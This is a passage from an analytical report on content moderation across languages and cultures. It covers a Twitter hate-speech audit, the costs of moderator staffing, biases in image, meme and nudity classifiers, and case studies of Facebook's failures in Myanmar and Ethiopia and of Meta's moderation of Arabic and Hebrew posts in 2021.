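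The change lowered India's share from 1.7% to 0.56% but left Kenya's at about 0.2%. In the earlier worked example, this would cut the classifier's precision in India from 58% to 31% and leave it at 14% in Kenya. A decision about labels would therefore remove more than half of the apparent difference in precision between the two countries.

Neither rate is the true one. The annotators were native or near-native speakers familiar with the local setting, but they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50), least in Spanish and most in Turkish. Having one person check all the hateful labels makes them more consistent across languages, but that person then makes the final decision on Indonesian, Turkish and Kenyan tweets and is unlikely to know all these places as well as the annotators did.

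### What Twitter removed

After five months, 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages had disappeared. Twitter itself removed at most that share. Account suspensions explain 8.6 percentage points, and the other 11.8 are individual deletions, which either Twitter or the user could have made. Before adjusting for account type, hateful tweets were only about 2.6 points more likely to disappear than other tweets in the same language, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between accounts, scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

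The audit found no significant difference between languages in how much more often hateful tweets were removed than other tweets. But with 32 to 181 hateful tweets per language, it could reliably detect only differences of about 18 to 26 percentage points. Three of the 32 hateful Portuguese tweets had been removed, which is compatible with a true removal rate anywhere from 3% to 24%. For English, the range is 16% to 38%. Twitter might therefore have removed hateful tweets in English twice as often as in Portuguese, or equally often. The country rates, which range from 8% in Nigeria (four tweets removed) to 19% in India, are similarly uncertain.

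The link between posting hate and account suspension did vary significantly across languages overall, although no single language differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In Arabic, Twitter had suspended 27% of all sampled users but only 12% of those who had posted a hateful tweet. Enforcement in Arabic seems to have mostly targeted other content, probably spam and pornography, since 59% of the Arabic tweets with adult content were also no longer available.

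### Triage: software ranks and people decide

A classifier that is too inaccurate to delete posts can still be used for triage, which means choosing the posts people should read first. In the audit, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets. If 290 of every 100,000 tweets are hateful, reviewers who read the top 3,200 would find about 145 hateful tweets. They would read about 22 tweets for each hateful one, compared with about 345 if they read at random.

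To estimate what this could achieve, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue for each language. The number of tweets that $M$ moderators can finish in a day is

$$N=\frac{M\times r\times h}{k},$$

where $r$ is the number of tweets each moderator reads per hour, $h$ the hours worked and $k$ the number of people who judge each tweet. With 100 tweets an hour, eight hours and three judges, each moderator accounts for about 267 finished tweets a day. The software puts tweets in order by multiplying the hate score by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's early engagement (likes, replies and reposts in its first ten minutes), so that reviewers reach popular tweets sooner.

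The main outcome is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that review would prevent, with engagement standing in for exposure. Two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, while 11% received 80% of the total. A review queue can therefore prevent much of the exposure even if it misses most hateful tweets.

The researchers took staffing figures from the company's autumn 2023 report and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate. With that workforce, review prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with reported numbers. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. The company had cut staff after the tweets appeared, so its 2022 workforce could probably have prevented more exposure.

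Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3%. Having one person judge each tweet instead of three would cut the total to 2.6%, and doubling the reading speed as well would cut it to 1.3%. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would cost 16.6% with three judges per tweet. These figures include only wages. They are also sensitive to the method, since the 7.9% estimate was 2.9% in an earlier version of the paper.

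### Are resources the constraint?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that so much hate stays online partly because of how platforms choose to spend money on moderation, not only because of technical limits. Spanish is the best evidence for this in the simulation. The software ranked Spanish tweets better than English or German ones, but the reported staff could reach only about 1% of hateful Spanish tweets, compared with 25% in German. Portuguese fits the same explanation. In both languages, more reviewers would help even if the software did not improve.

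The enforcement results support the same conclusion. Tweets that all three annotators had marked as hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one had marked, so ambiguity does not explain the low removal rate. Twitter also did not seem to concentrate on the hateful tweets that people were engaging with. It did act against scams and adult content. Automated accounts post these in bulk, which may make them easier to find, but most of the difference remained when the researchers allowed for signs of automation. This does not show that hate is as easy to find as scams. An obviously hateful tweet is easy to recognise once someone sees it, but only one in several hundred tweets in the audit's samples was such a case.

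The argument is weaker for Arabic and Turkish, because the number of people needed depends largely on the quality of the software. At the wages the researchers assumed, English, French and German together would need only about 2,000 of the 21,665 positions, though English alone has more tweets than the other seven languages combined. Nearly all the rest would go to the other five languages, and the researchers identify Arabic and Turkish as the languages that drive the total. A better Turkish classifier would let the same reviewers find more hate, so companies could pay for better classifiers partly in place of hiring more reviewers. The simulation used public models without retraining them, so it gives little indication of how good a Turkish system could be if a company invested in one.

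The simulation also assumes that reviewers are always right and act before more people see the tweet. It counts the hateful tweets they reach but not the harmless ones they might wrongly remove. This matters more when local knowledge is scarce. The study's wage estimate, for example, treats all Arabic moderation as work done in Egypt at $4.53 an hour. Egyptian reviewers may not recognise a Moroccan insult, and hiring people who know each dialect could be harder and more expensive than the estimate implies.

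The researchers compare the cost with the largest fines under two laws, 6% of global revenue under the European Union's Digital Services Act and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. The 7.9% for all eight languages is above the European maximum and below the British one, but neither law requires a company to moderate the whole world. French and German together would cost 0.8%, far below the European maximum. Arabic and Turkish, where moderation is most expensive, mostly fall outside both laws, so the fines give companies little reason to improve moderation in those languages.

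### One day on a platform that has since changed hands

Data from a single day are enough to compare how common different kinds of post were and how well software ranked them that day, but not to measure how well moderation works during an election or an outbreak of violence, when new insults spread quickly and mistakes may do the most damage. The sample also leaves out private messages and anything that Twitter deleted within ten minutes, and the annotators judged only text. On other platforms, hateful posts may be more or less common and may target different people.

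Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, about a month after the tweets appeared, and the researchers checked for removals in February 2023. They argue that Twitter would have made most of its removal decisions in the first weeks, under the old moderation team. The new management later restored some suspended accounts, which could have made removal look rarer than it was. The researchers found 31 of these accounts in their data, but none had posted a tweet labelled as hateful, and leaving them out did not change the results.

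The figures are still a poor guide to how X enforces its rules now. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*, X dropped its restrictions on misgendering in April 2023 and later its policies on election and crisis misinformation, but otherwise left its core definition of hate speech essentially unchanged. X could still enforce similar rules differently. For *X Content Moderation Failure*, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate reported 300 hateful posts to X after the sale, and 259 of them (86%) were still up a week later. This figure is not directly comparable to the audit's 80%, because the group picked clear violations from 100 accounts and reported them to X, whereas the audit followed a random sample of tweets for five months, including tweets that users may never have reported.

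## Tests of systems that judge images and memes

The annotators of the Twitter samples judged only text, but the meaning of many posts depends on a picture, alone or combined with its caption. A system that judges pictures makes a recognition error when it fails to identify an object, symbol or reference. It makes a rule error when it identifies the item correctly but applies a norm that the community does not share. Most of the early research studied recognition, starting with where training pictures come from.

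### Where the pictures come from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections that developers often used to train image classifiers. Among pictures whose country could be identified, about 45% of ImageNet and 32% of Open Images came from the United States, while China and India together supplied about 3% of each. The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of people from their own communities, such as bridegrooms. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label the bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour.

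*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Each system had five guesses per photograph. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with incomes above $3,500, and about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems mistook soap in a Nepalese home for food.

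Those systems are obsolete, but the data remain skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, in three large collections. Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% named one in the United States, Britain or Canada, 3.8% one in Africa and 1.8% one in South America. Most captions may not name a place, so these shares could differ from those of the full collections. South America's share was higher among Spanish captions, at 26.4% in one collection.

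More data has helped with some of this. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Going from 10 to 100 billion raised one model's accuracy at guessing where a Dollar Street picture was taken from 35.9% to 41.7%, with the same amount of computation. But the accuracy gap between income groups stayed at 29–33 points for every model and data size. The researchers conclude that more data reduces disparities, but their figures support this only for disparities between regions in another dataset, where the gaps were already below six points. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well vision models handle unfamiliar data, also found that better models improved on Dollar Street pictures from all income groups, but most on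 those from richer homes.

Some of the income gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street's photographers documented how families meet a need, so a picture of the charcoal a family in Malawi uses to clean its teeth has the label "toothpaste". A system that answers "charcoal" is marked wrong. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare labels with the objects shown and found a mismatch in 38% of pictures on average. When they described objects by function instead ("object used for sleeping" for both a bed and a straw mat), the gap between rich and poor homes shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text.

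Current vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, recognise far more than the systems of 2019. According to *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), GPT-5 identified 92.7% of dishes in a multiple-choice test, but named the right country for only 78.4%. Results still vary by region. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95% of picture questions correctly for China and 67% for Algeria. *Polytropos* (2026) reports that models named the right culture for 80% of museum objects from East Asia, 55% of those from Europe and 25% of those from the Americas. The low European figure does not fit a simple division between Western and non-Western cultures. None of these tests measures moderation, but a model that cannot identify where an object comes from is unlikely to interpret correctly what it means to the people who use it.

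### How CLIP filtering changes the mix

Web pictures often come with useless captions, so developers filter them, much as they filter text for pretraining. A common filter is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with English text. It turns the picture into one list of numbers, $u$, and the caption into another, $v$, and scores how closely they point in the same direction:

$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

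The developer keeps pairs that score above a threshold. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from a public web collection, keeping the top 30%. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. Their share of the filtered data is therefore about

$$\frac{0.355\times 0.48}{0.30}=57\%,$$

and only about a fifth of the captions in other languages survive. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains mostly had low pass rates, while American and British news sites did well. Captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" failed more often than those with other identity terms.

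The filter often removed more from groups that were already scarce, which Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification. Among pictures with a single face, software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Race did not follow this pattern. Pass rates were lowest for pictures that CLIP associated with Asian people, and were progressively higher for white, Latino and Black people.

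Software inferred all these groups, sometimes incorrectly. Some groups may also appear more often on websites with careful captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would favour them. The regional gaps were smaller among English captions, so language explains part of them.

The Google DeepMind team found that models trained on CLIP-filtered pairs did best on standard Western benchmarks but did worse on tests of cultural diversity than a model trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would therefore choose the filter. This is stronger evidence than the audits of text filters because it compares trained models, not just what the filters removed.

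### Memes in six languages

Memes are hard to moderate because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general vision-language models on existing sets of Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish memes. The researchers wrote the instructions either in English or in the meme's language, and ran each version both with no examples and with one example per label. Native speakers chose the examples as typical of the local meme culture. The table gives macro F1 scores averaged over the six languages.

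| | English instructions | Native instructions | English, with examples | Native, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 67 | 66 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 55 | 66 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57 | 55 | 65 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52 | 49 | 52 | 56 |
| CogVLM2 (English) | 48 | 30 | 53 | 52 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese) | 48 | 29 | 44 | 53 |
| InstructBLIP | 31 | 39 | 58 | 59 |

The paper recommends native-language instructions, but using them without examples lowered the scores of five of the seven models. Adding examples helped more consistently, raising every model's score when the instructions were in the native language.

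Average scores hide which error a model makes. These are the rates for Arabic memes:

| | Harmless memes flagged | Hateful memes missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, English instructions | 22% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, Arabic instructions | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini, Arabic with examples | 10% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English instructions | 4% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Arabic instructions | 2% | 54% |
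| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Arabic with examples | 4% | 33% |

Wang, Ren and colleagues suggest that Arabic instructions made GPT-4o mini react to aggressive words even when the context was harmless. Adding examples corrected this, but the model then missed five times as many hateful memes. With Arabic instructions and examples, its F1 score was higher than with English instructions alone, but its balanced accuracy was lower (77% compared with 82%). Cautious flagging helps F1 here because 87% of the Arabic memes are harmless. The examples helped Gemini more clearly, since it caught more hateful memes and flagged only slightly more harmless ones.

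The researchers also tested two kinds of specialised model, each trained on memes in one language. Some did well on a related language, such as a model trained on Spanish memes and tested on Italian ones, but they did far worse on distant languages. The general models were more dependable across languages, so a company with no local training data has a reason to prefer them.

### Why translating a meme first fails

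In the study, every model did worse on translated captions than on captions in their original language, so a company may not avoid these problems by translating every meme into English.

One Arabic meme shows a person reacting with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint. Its caption, literally "you made me hate girls", is a harmless way to express frustration in an argument. In English, the words look like hatred of a protected group, and the model flagged the meme. Translation can also hide hate. It often turned Bengali sarcasm into bland statements, and it turned Arabic dialect expressions and references to regional politics into generic phrases.

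Some of the drop in scores after translation may come from a mismatch between caption and picture, rather than only from lost meaning. The researchers translated only the caption, so a model might receive an image containing Arabic writing with an English caption. Scores also fell for translated German captions, even though native speakers gave the German-to-English translations full marks for preserving meaning. A system that also translated the words in the image might do better.

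The German results are weak evidence for another reason. The paper describes all six sets as local memes, but it credits the 179 German ones to Multi3Hate, a dataset of memes translated from English. Larger collections of local memes are starting to appear. *AHA-Memes* (2026) provides 5,000 Arabic memes that people labelled by type of hate, whereas the Arabic set in the six-language study has only 398 hateful memes.

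### Whether models apply Western norms

The scores that Wang, Ren and colleagues report do not establish their conclusion that models converge on Western norms. Gemini scored higher on Arabic memes (76) than on English ones (65), and the memes, labels and definitions of hate all differed between languages. Testing that conclusion would require people from several countries to judge the same memes.

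Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, prepared 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They took English captions from a meme website, had native speakers correct machine translations, and placed the translated text on the original pictures. At least five people each from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled the memes in their own language.

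Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, compared with 79% for random groups of annotators. Nationality therefore added modestly to the disagreement that any two groups would have, as it did for the English posts in CREHate. The United States and India agreed least, on 67%. Memes about transgender people were the most divisive, and American and Chinese majorities agreed on only 42% of them.

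The researchers then tested five large models, all since superseded, on the memes in each language, with two ways of presenting the caption. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model's answers matched the American labels best. On the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian. It still matched the American labels better than the Indian ones when the memes were in Hindi. Writing the instructions in the local language made no consistent difference, and telling the model which country to consider usually made the match slightly worse.

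The American lead may have other causes. American annotators agreed with each other most, which makes their majority labels easier to predict. They also labelled the fewest memes as hate, 51% compared with 63% for the Chinese. A model that never flagged anything would match 49% of the American labels and 37% of the Chinese ones, so a model that is reluctant to flag would match the Americans better for that reason alone. Neither explanation accounts for the full ranking. GPT-4o matched the Indian annotators less well than the Mexicans, who agreed with each other least, and the Chinese, who flagged the most. The study is reasonable evidence that models from 2024 leaned towards American judgements of memes from an English-language website, but weaker evidence about memes that Indians or Mexicans make for each other.

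### Nudity and "raciness" classifiers

Early nudity detectors calculated how much of a picture was skin. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) notes that this method was sensitive to lighting and skin colour. If a developer defined "skin" using mostly light-skinned people, the detector could count too few of the pixels on a dark-skinned body as skin and miss nudity. Neural networks trained on labelled pictures have replaced this method, so any such bias now depends on those pictures and labels.

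Some commercial tools also score how sexually suggestive, or "racy", a picture is. The Pulitzer Center's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023) presents a Guardian investigation that found such tools rated photographs of women as more suggestive than those of men, especially if they showed nipples, pregnant bellies or exercise. Her Circle, a women's website, reports that Microsoft's tool rated a picture of a pregnant belly as suggestive with 90% confidence. The journalists also tested the tools on pictures of breast examinations from the US National Cancer Institute. According to the news site Al Bawaba, Google's tool gave one of these pictures its highest score for raciness, Microsoft's rated it as explicitly sexual with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity.

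The three answers to the medical picture may not all be mistakes, and if they are, they are different kinds of mistake. Amazon's label may accurately describe a bare breast, and whether the picture should come down depends on the platform's rule about medical images. Microsoft's answer is wrong about the picture's purpose. A raciness score combines what the picture shows with someone's view of what is sexual, so a company that uses the score also adopts that view.

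These tests show what the tools returned, not what platforms removed. In its investigation, the Guardian reported only that such algorithms may have suppressed many pictures of women. Comparing women with men also does not isolate the effects of skin tone or traditional dress. A controlled test of skin tone would change only the colour of the skin and keep the pose, lighting and clothing the same. A controlled test of dress would compare garments that expose the same parts of the body, such as a ceremonial costume and a swimsuit.

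Even a perfect detector could treat communities unequally. For example, a platform might ban pictures of women's bare breasts, which one community's ceremonial dress leaves uncovered. A detector that correctly finds nudity would remove that community's photographs of its own ceremonies, but not those of a neighbouring community that dresses differently. Training the detector on more pictures of the ceremony would help only if the platform first decided to make an exception for it.

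### Telling recognition errors from rule errors

Experimenters can separate the possible causes of a wrong label by supplying one piece of missing information at a time. *NormViz* (2026) tests 21 models on social norms in 16 countries. Adding a written description of the picture raised the score of one open model, Molmo 2 8B, from 5.0% to 30.1%. The description contained what the model had failed to see, so poor recognition had affected at least a quarter of its results. The remaining failures could come from not knowing the norm, or from knowing it and reasoning badly.

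In tests by Bui and colleagues, one open model, LLaVA OneVision, apparently had trouble reading the Hindi text in memes. When the researchers typed the caption into the prompt as well as showing the picture, the model's agreement with the American labels rose from 58% to 64%.

People also make both kinds of error. In Multi3Hate, only the German annotators labelled a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" as hate. The caption alludes to New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, which led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and to a dispute over refugees. A reader who has not heard of that night cannot tell whom the meme attacks.

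To find out how common such gaps are, Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why annotators from the two countries disagreed about certain memes. About 54% of the explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, which are differences in rules. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that do not exist in the other country, which are closer to differences in recognition. The rest concerned ambiguity and language errors. The sample is small, and the participants were explaining other people's answers. But if the proportions are roughly right, most of the disagreement would remain even if an American annotator or a model learned every Indian reference.

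A model may also judge norms less accurately for some countries than for others. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether models can match pictures to a country's values. Average accuracy was 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 70.2% overall. Asking a model to "apply Mexican norms" could therefore replace a foreign rule with a poor guess at the local one.

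## Case reports from Myanmar, Ethiopia and the Arabic-speaking world

Tests and samples can show how often moderation systems make mistakes, but they rarely show how a particular mistake came about inside a company or what happened to the people it affected. The main evidence on those questions comes from a small number of investigations and lawsuits, most of them about Facebook during armed conflicts.

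### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. Hatred of the Rohingya had circulated on Facebook for years. Quartz's *In Myanmar, Facebook has now turned into a beast, UN investigators say* describes racist cartoons, falsified images and staged news reports from an ultra-nationalist monk, government and military accounts, and others. Marzuki Darusman, chair of the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters in March 2018 that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media", according to Time.

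The mission published its findings later that year and called Facebook's response to hate speech slow and ineffective. The mission had itself reported a post that accused a human rights defender of working with it and called him a "national traitor". Commenters wrote that someone should kill him. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission had approached a contact at the company, but months afterwards the mission still found at least 16 copies.

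Poor detection cannot explain those four answers, because the mission had already pointed Facebook to the post. The reviewers or software assessing the reports either misinterpreted the Burmese text or misapplied the rule. Facebook had few Burmese-speaking reviewers for most of this period, so a language failure is plausible, but the mission could not see how Facebook had reached its decisions.

Moderation software also had trouble with Burmese because most phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a font that stores Burmese text differently from Unicode, the international standard. For example, one common vowel sign is stored before its consonant in Zawgyi and after it in Unicode, although both look the same in the right font. A blocklist of slurs stored in Unicode would miss many of the same slurs typed in Zawgyi, and a classifier trained on one encoding would receive scrambled spelling from the other.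 More training posts would not solve this unless the company also identified each post's encoding or trained on both. Myanmar began an official switch to Unicode in October 2019.

Facebook also commissioned an assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy and network of member companies, which did the work between May and September 2018. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that Facebook paid for it but BSR kept editorial control. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), Warofka, Facebook's product policy manager, accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 the company was not "doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. When the UN mission reported, Facebook had similarly admitted that it was "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018).

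These admissions concern effort and speed, and don't show how much of the failure came from language, staffing or priorities. BSR's summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), puts much of the emphasis on conditions in the country, where most people were still developing digital literacy and the rule of law was weak. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the assessment "anodyne" and argues that it does not read like the confession news outlets had reported.

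In 2024, UN investigators who collect evidence for criminal cases reported that Myanmar's military had secretly run the hate campaign through a network of Facebook pages. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that the investigators analysed posts from 43 pages. This finding complicates the idea that Facebook mainly lacked local knowledge, because a platform can sometimes uncover such a network from shared administrators or synchronised posting without understanding the posts. Better Burmese classifiers would have helped with individual posts, but the people running the pages could have brought them back with new wording.

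Rohingya activists also complained of the opposite error, telling The Daily Beast in 2017 that Facebook was censoring their posts, as Quartz recounts. Nobody has published the number of wrongful removals, so it is impossible to say whether they were as common as missed incitement.

The mission recommended that platforms in Myanmar base their moderation on international human rights law, according to the text reprinted in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. This makes more sense than simply adopting local norms in a country where many people shared the hostility to the Rohingya. Moderators needed local knowledge to understand the posts, but local majority opinion would have been a poor guide to which posts to allow.

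Serious hate speech still appears on Facebook in Myanmar. For Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), researchers monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year and found 612 posts with hate speech serious enough to require action. They focused on the 232 on Facebook. This kind of monitoring doesn't show whether such posts are more or less common than in 2017.

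### Ethiopia

From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's government and its allies fought the Tigrayan People's Liberation Front, which had governed the northern region of Tigray. Amnesty International's *‘A death sentence for my father’* (2023) examines Facebook posts that targeted Tigrayans during the war. Its title refers to the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region.

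*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the Facebook posts that preceded Meareg's killing. In October 2021, a viral post identified him as Tigrayan and alleged that he had links to the TPLF. Users called him a "snake" and a threat to the Amhara community. Some commenters complained that the posts only served to warn him, and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. According to an allAfrica article written from the claimants' side, his son Abrham had reported two posts that gave his father's location, and Facebook removed neither before the killing.

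In Bahir Dar in late 2021, calling a man a Tigrayan with TPLF links marked him as a wartime enemy, though a reviewer without local knowledge might have read the original post as only a political accusation. Even such a reviewer, if competent in the language, should have recognised the danger, because the posts told hostile readers where to find a private individual and the comments urged them to act. Abrham's reports also gave Facebook a chance to correct any failure of detection. If his account is accurate, Facebook failed on these two posts in how it handled the reports.

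Meta had received warnings about Ethiopia. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels through which local groups could report dangerous posts. Meta has such a channel for organisations it calls trusted partners. But Ethiopian partners found the company complacent, Gathimba reports, and one said Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". If so, Meta did not use the context that local people had supplied.

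Amnesty also blames the way Facebook ranks posts. According to Addis Standard's *Amnesty International exposes Facebook’s role in human rights abuses in Ethiopia*, Amnesty argues that Meta's algorithms and business practices may have contributed to the violence and that Meta failed to act despite repeated warnings from Ethiopian groups. Ranking and moderation are separate systems that can make each other's failures worse. A post that moderation misses probably does little harm if only ten people see it, but a ranking system that rewards strong reactions may show it to thousands.

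It is hard to prove that ranking spread the posts about Meareg, because a post can also go viral when people forward it to friends or search for it. Isolating the effect of ranking would require comparing the posts' actual audience with their likely audience in a feed that did not reward engagement, and only Meta has the data for that. Gathimba also alleges, based on an internal company document, that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals could hurt its engagement figures. If this is true, the failure was a business choice, and a more accurate classifier might have changed little because the company would have left up posts it knew about.

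### The case in Kenya's courts

In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in Kenya. They chose Kenya because Sama, a Meta contractor, was then reviewing Facebook posts from Ethiopia in Nairobi. Fisseha, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty, had been falsely accused in Facebook posts of being a TPLF agent.

In the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the petitioners allege that Meta failed to remove incitement, that its algorithm recommended such posts, and that it treated users in Africa worse than users elsewhere. They want the court to make Meta demote viral hate, hire enough moderators with the right languages and cultural knowledge, and create a compensation fund. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* puts the fund at 1.6 billion dollars.

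In court, Meta has so far disputed where the case should be heard. It argued that the events took place in Ethiopia, that it had no employees in Kenya, that Sama had stopped moderating for it in March 2023, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to courts in California. On 3 April 2025, Justice L. N. Mugambi refused to strike out the petition, because it was about human rights and concerned what moderators in Kenya did or failed to do. Mugambi also asked the Chief Justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges. Meta then asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025).

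The ruling proves none of the allegations. Under the precedents that Mugambi cited, a Kenyan court should strike out a claim only if it is hopeless, and should express no view on its merits in doing so. The questions the judge sent to the larger bench include whether there is "intentional algorithmic bias" between regions.

The court was due to hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026 to new evidence that the petitioners want to add. Nearly four years after they filed the case, the court has not tried their claims. Two other Kenyan cases against Meta, one by a former Sama moderator and one by a group of 183 moderators, concern working conditions and dismissals. Nothias reports that in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both to continue.

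### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that governed Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent review of possible bias in how Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content, and Meta commissioned BSR to conduct it.

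In September 2022, BSR reported that Meta had wrongly removed content and missed harmful content in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user, and the evidence indicated that it had missed more harmful content in Hebrew. Its software also flagged potentially harmful posts before anyone reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. A likely reason is that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks.

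The Arabic classifier exposed Arabic speakers to more wrongful flagging, while the lack of a Hebrew classifier left the targets of Hebrew incitement with less protection. This differs from the usual picture of a neglected language. Some Israelis incited violence against other Israelis, so an Israeli could benefit from the missing classifier as a speaker and be harmed by it as a target.

BSR gave Meta two "possible root causes" to investigate for the wrongful removals in Arabic. The classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. These problems could reinforce each other, because Meta trained its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. Hebrew is more standardised, and most of its reviewers probably knew both the language and the local context. BSR did not publish error rates by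 dialect.

The comparison per user also has a limit. Suppose each user writes $n$ posts, a share $p$ of them break the rules, and the company wrongly removes a share $f$ of the rest. Then

$$\text{wrongful removals per user}=n(1-p)f.$$

If $p$ is 5% and $f$ is 1% in both languages, people who write 40 posts will lose 0.38 harmless posts on average and people who write 20 will lose 0.19, although the system is equally accurate for both groups. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers but had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. It therefore makes a good case that Palestinians had more posts wrongly removed, but a weaker one that an individual harmless post in Arabic was more likely to be removed.

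The best-documented mistake was made by a person rather than a classifier. An employee of a Meta contractor was adding terms from a US Treasury list to a blocklist of hashtags. The list included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and the employee blocked #AlAqsa. Anyone familiar with Jerusalem could have pointed out that Instagram users call the city's Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, by the same name. Israeli police had entered the mosque during prayers on 7 May, and the block hid posts with the hashtag from search results while people were using it to discuss these events. BSR blamed a lack of oversight and recommended that Meta's own staff approve such additions.

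Heavy caseloads and account penalties also caused some of the harm. On peak days there were up to ten times as many cases as normal, and Meta's staff told BSR they had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. Each wrongful removal could give the user a strike, and strikes could make an account or its posts harder to find. Users who did not appeal kept their false strikes.

Many Palestinians also suspected that Meta was hiding their posts. BSR found some explanations unrelated to the posts' content. Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared content in the area, and two technical faults had affected Instagram stories worldwide. Other causes are still possible, but a fall in a post's audience is weak evidence of discrimination by itself.

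BSR found several instances of what it called unintentional bias, in which a rule that looks neutral affects some people differently, but no evidence of intentional bias. Meta's rule on dangerous organisations and individuals draws partly on US government terrorist lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. In most places, praising a listed group means praising an armed organisation, but in Gaza a listed group ran the government, and the rule made no exception for praise of its work in office. A resident who thanked the authorities for repairing a road could therefore break the rule, which is an example of emergent bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

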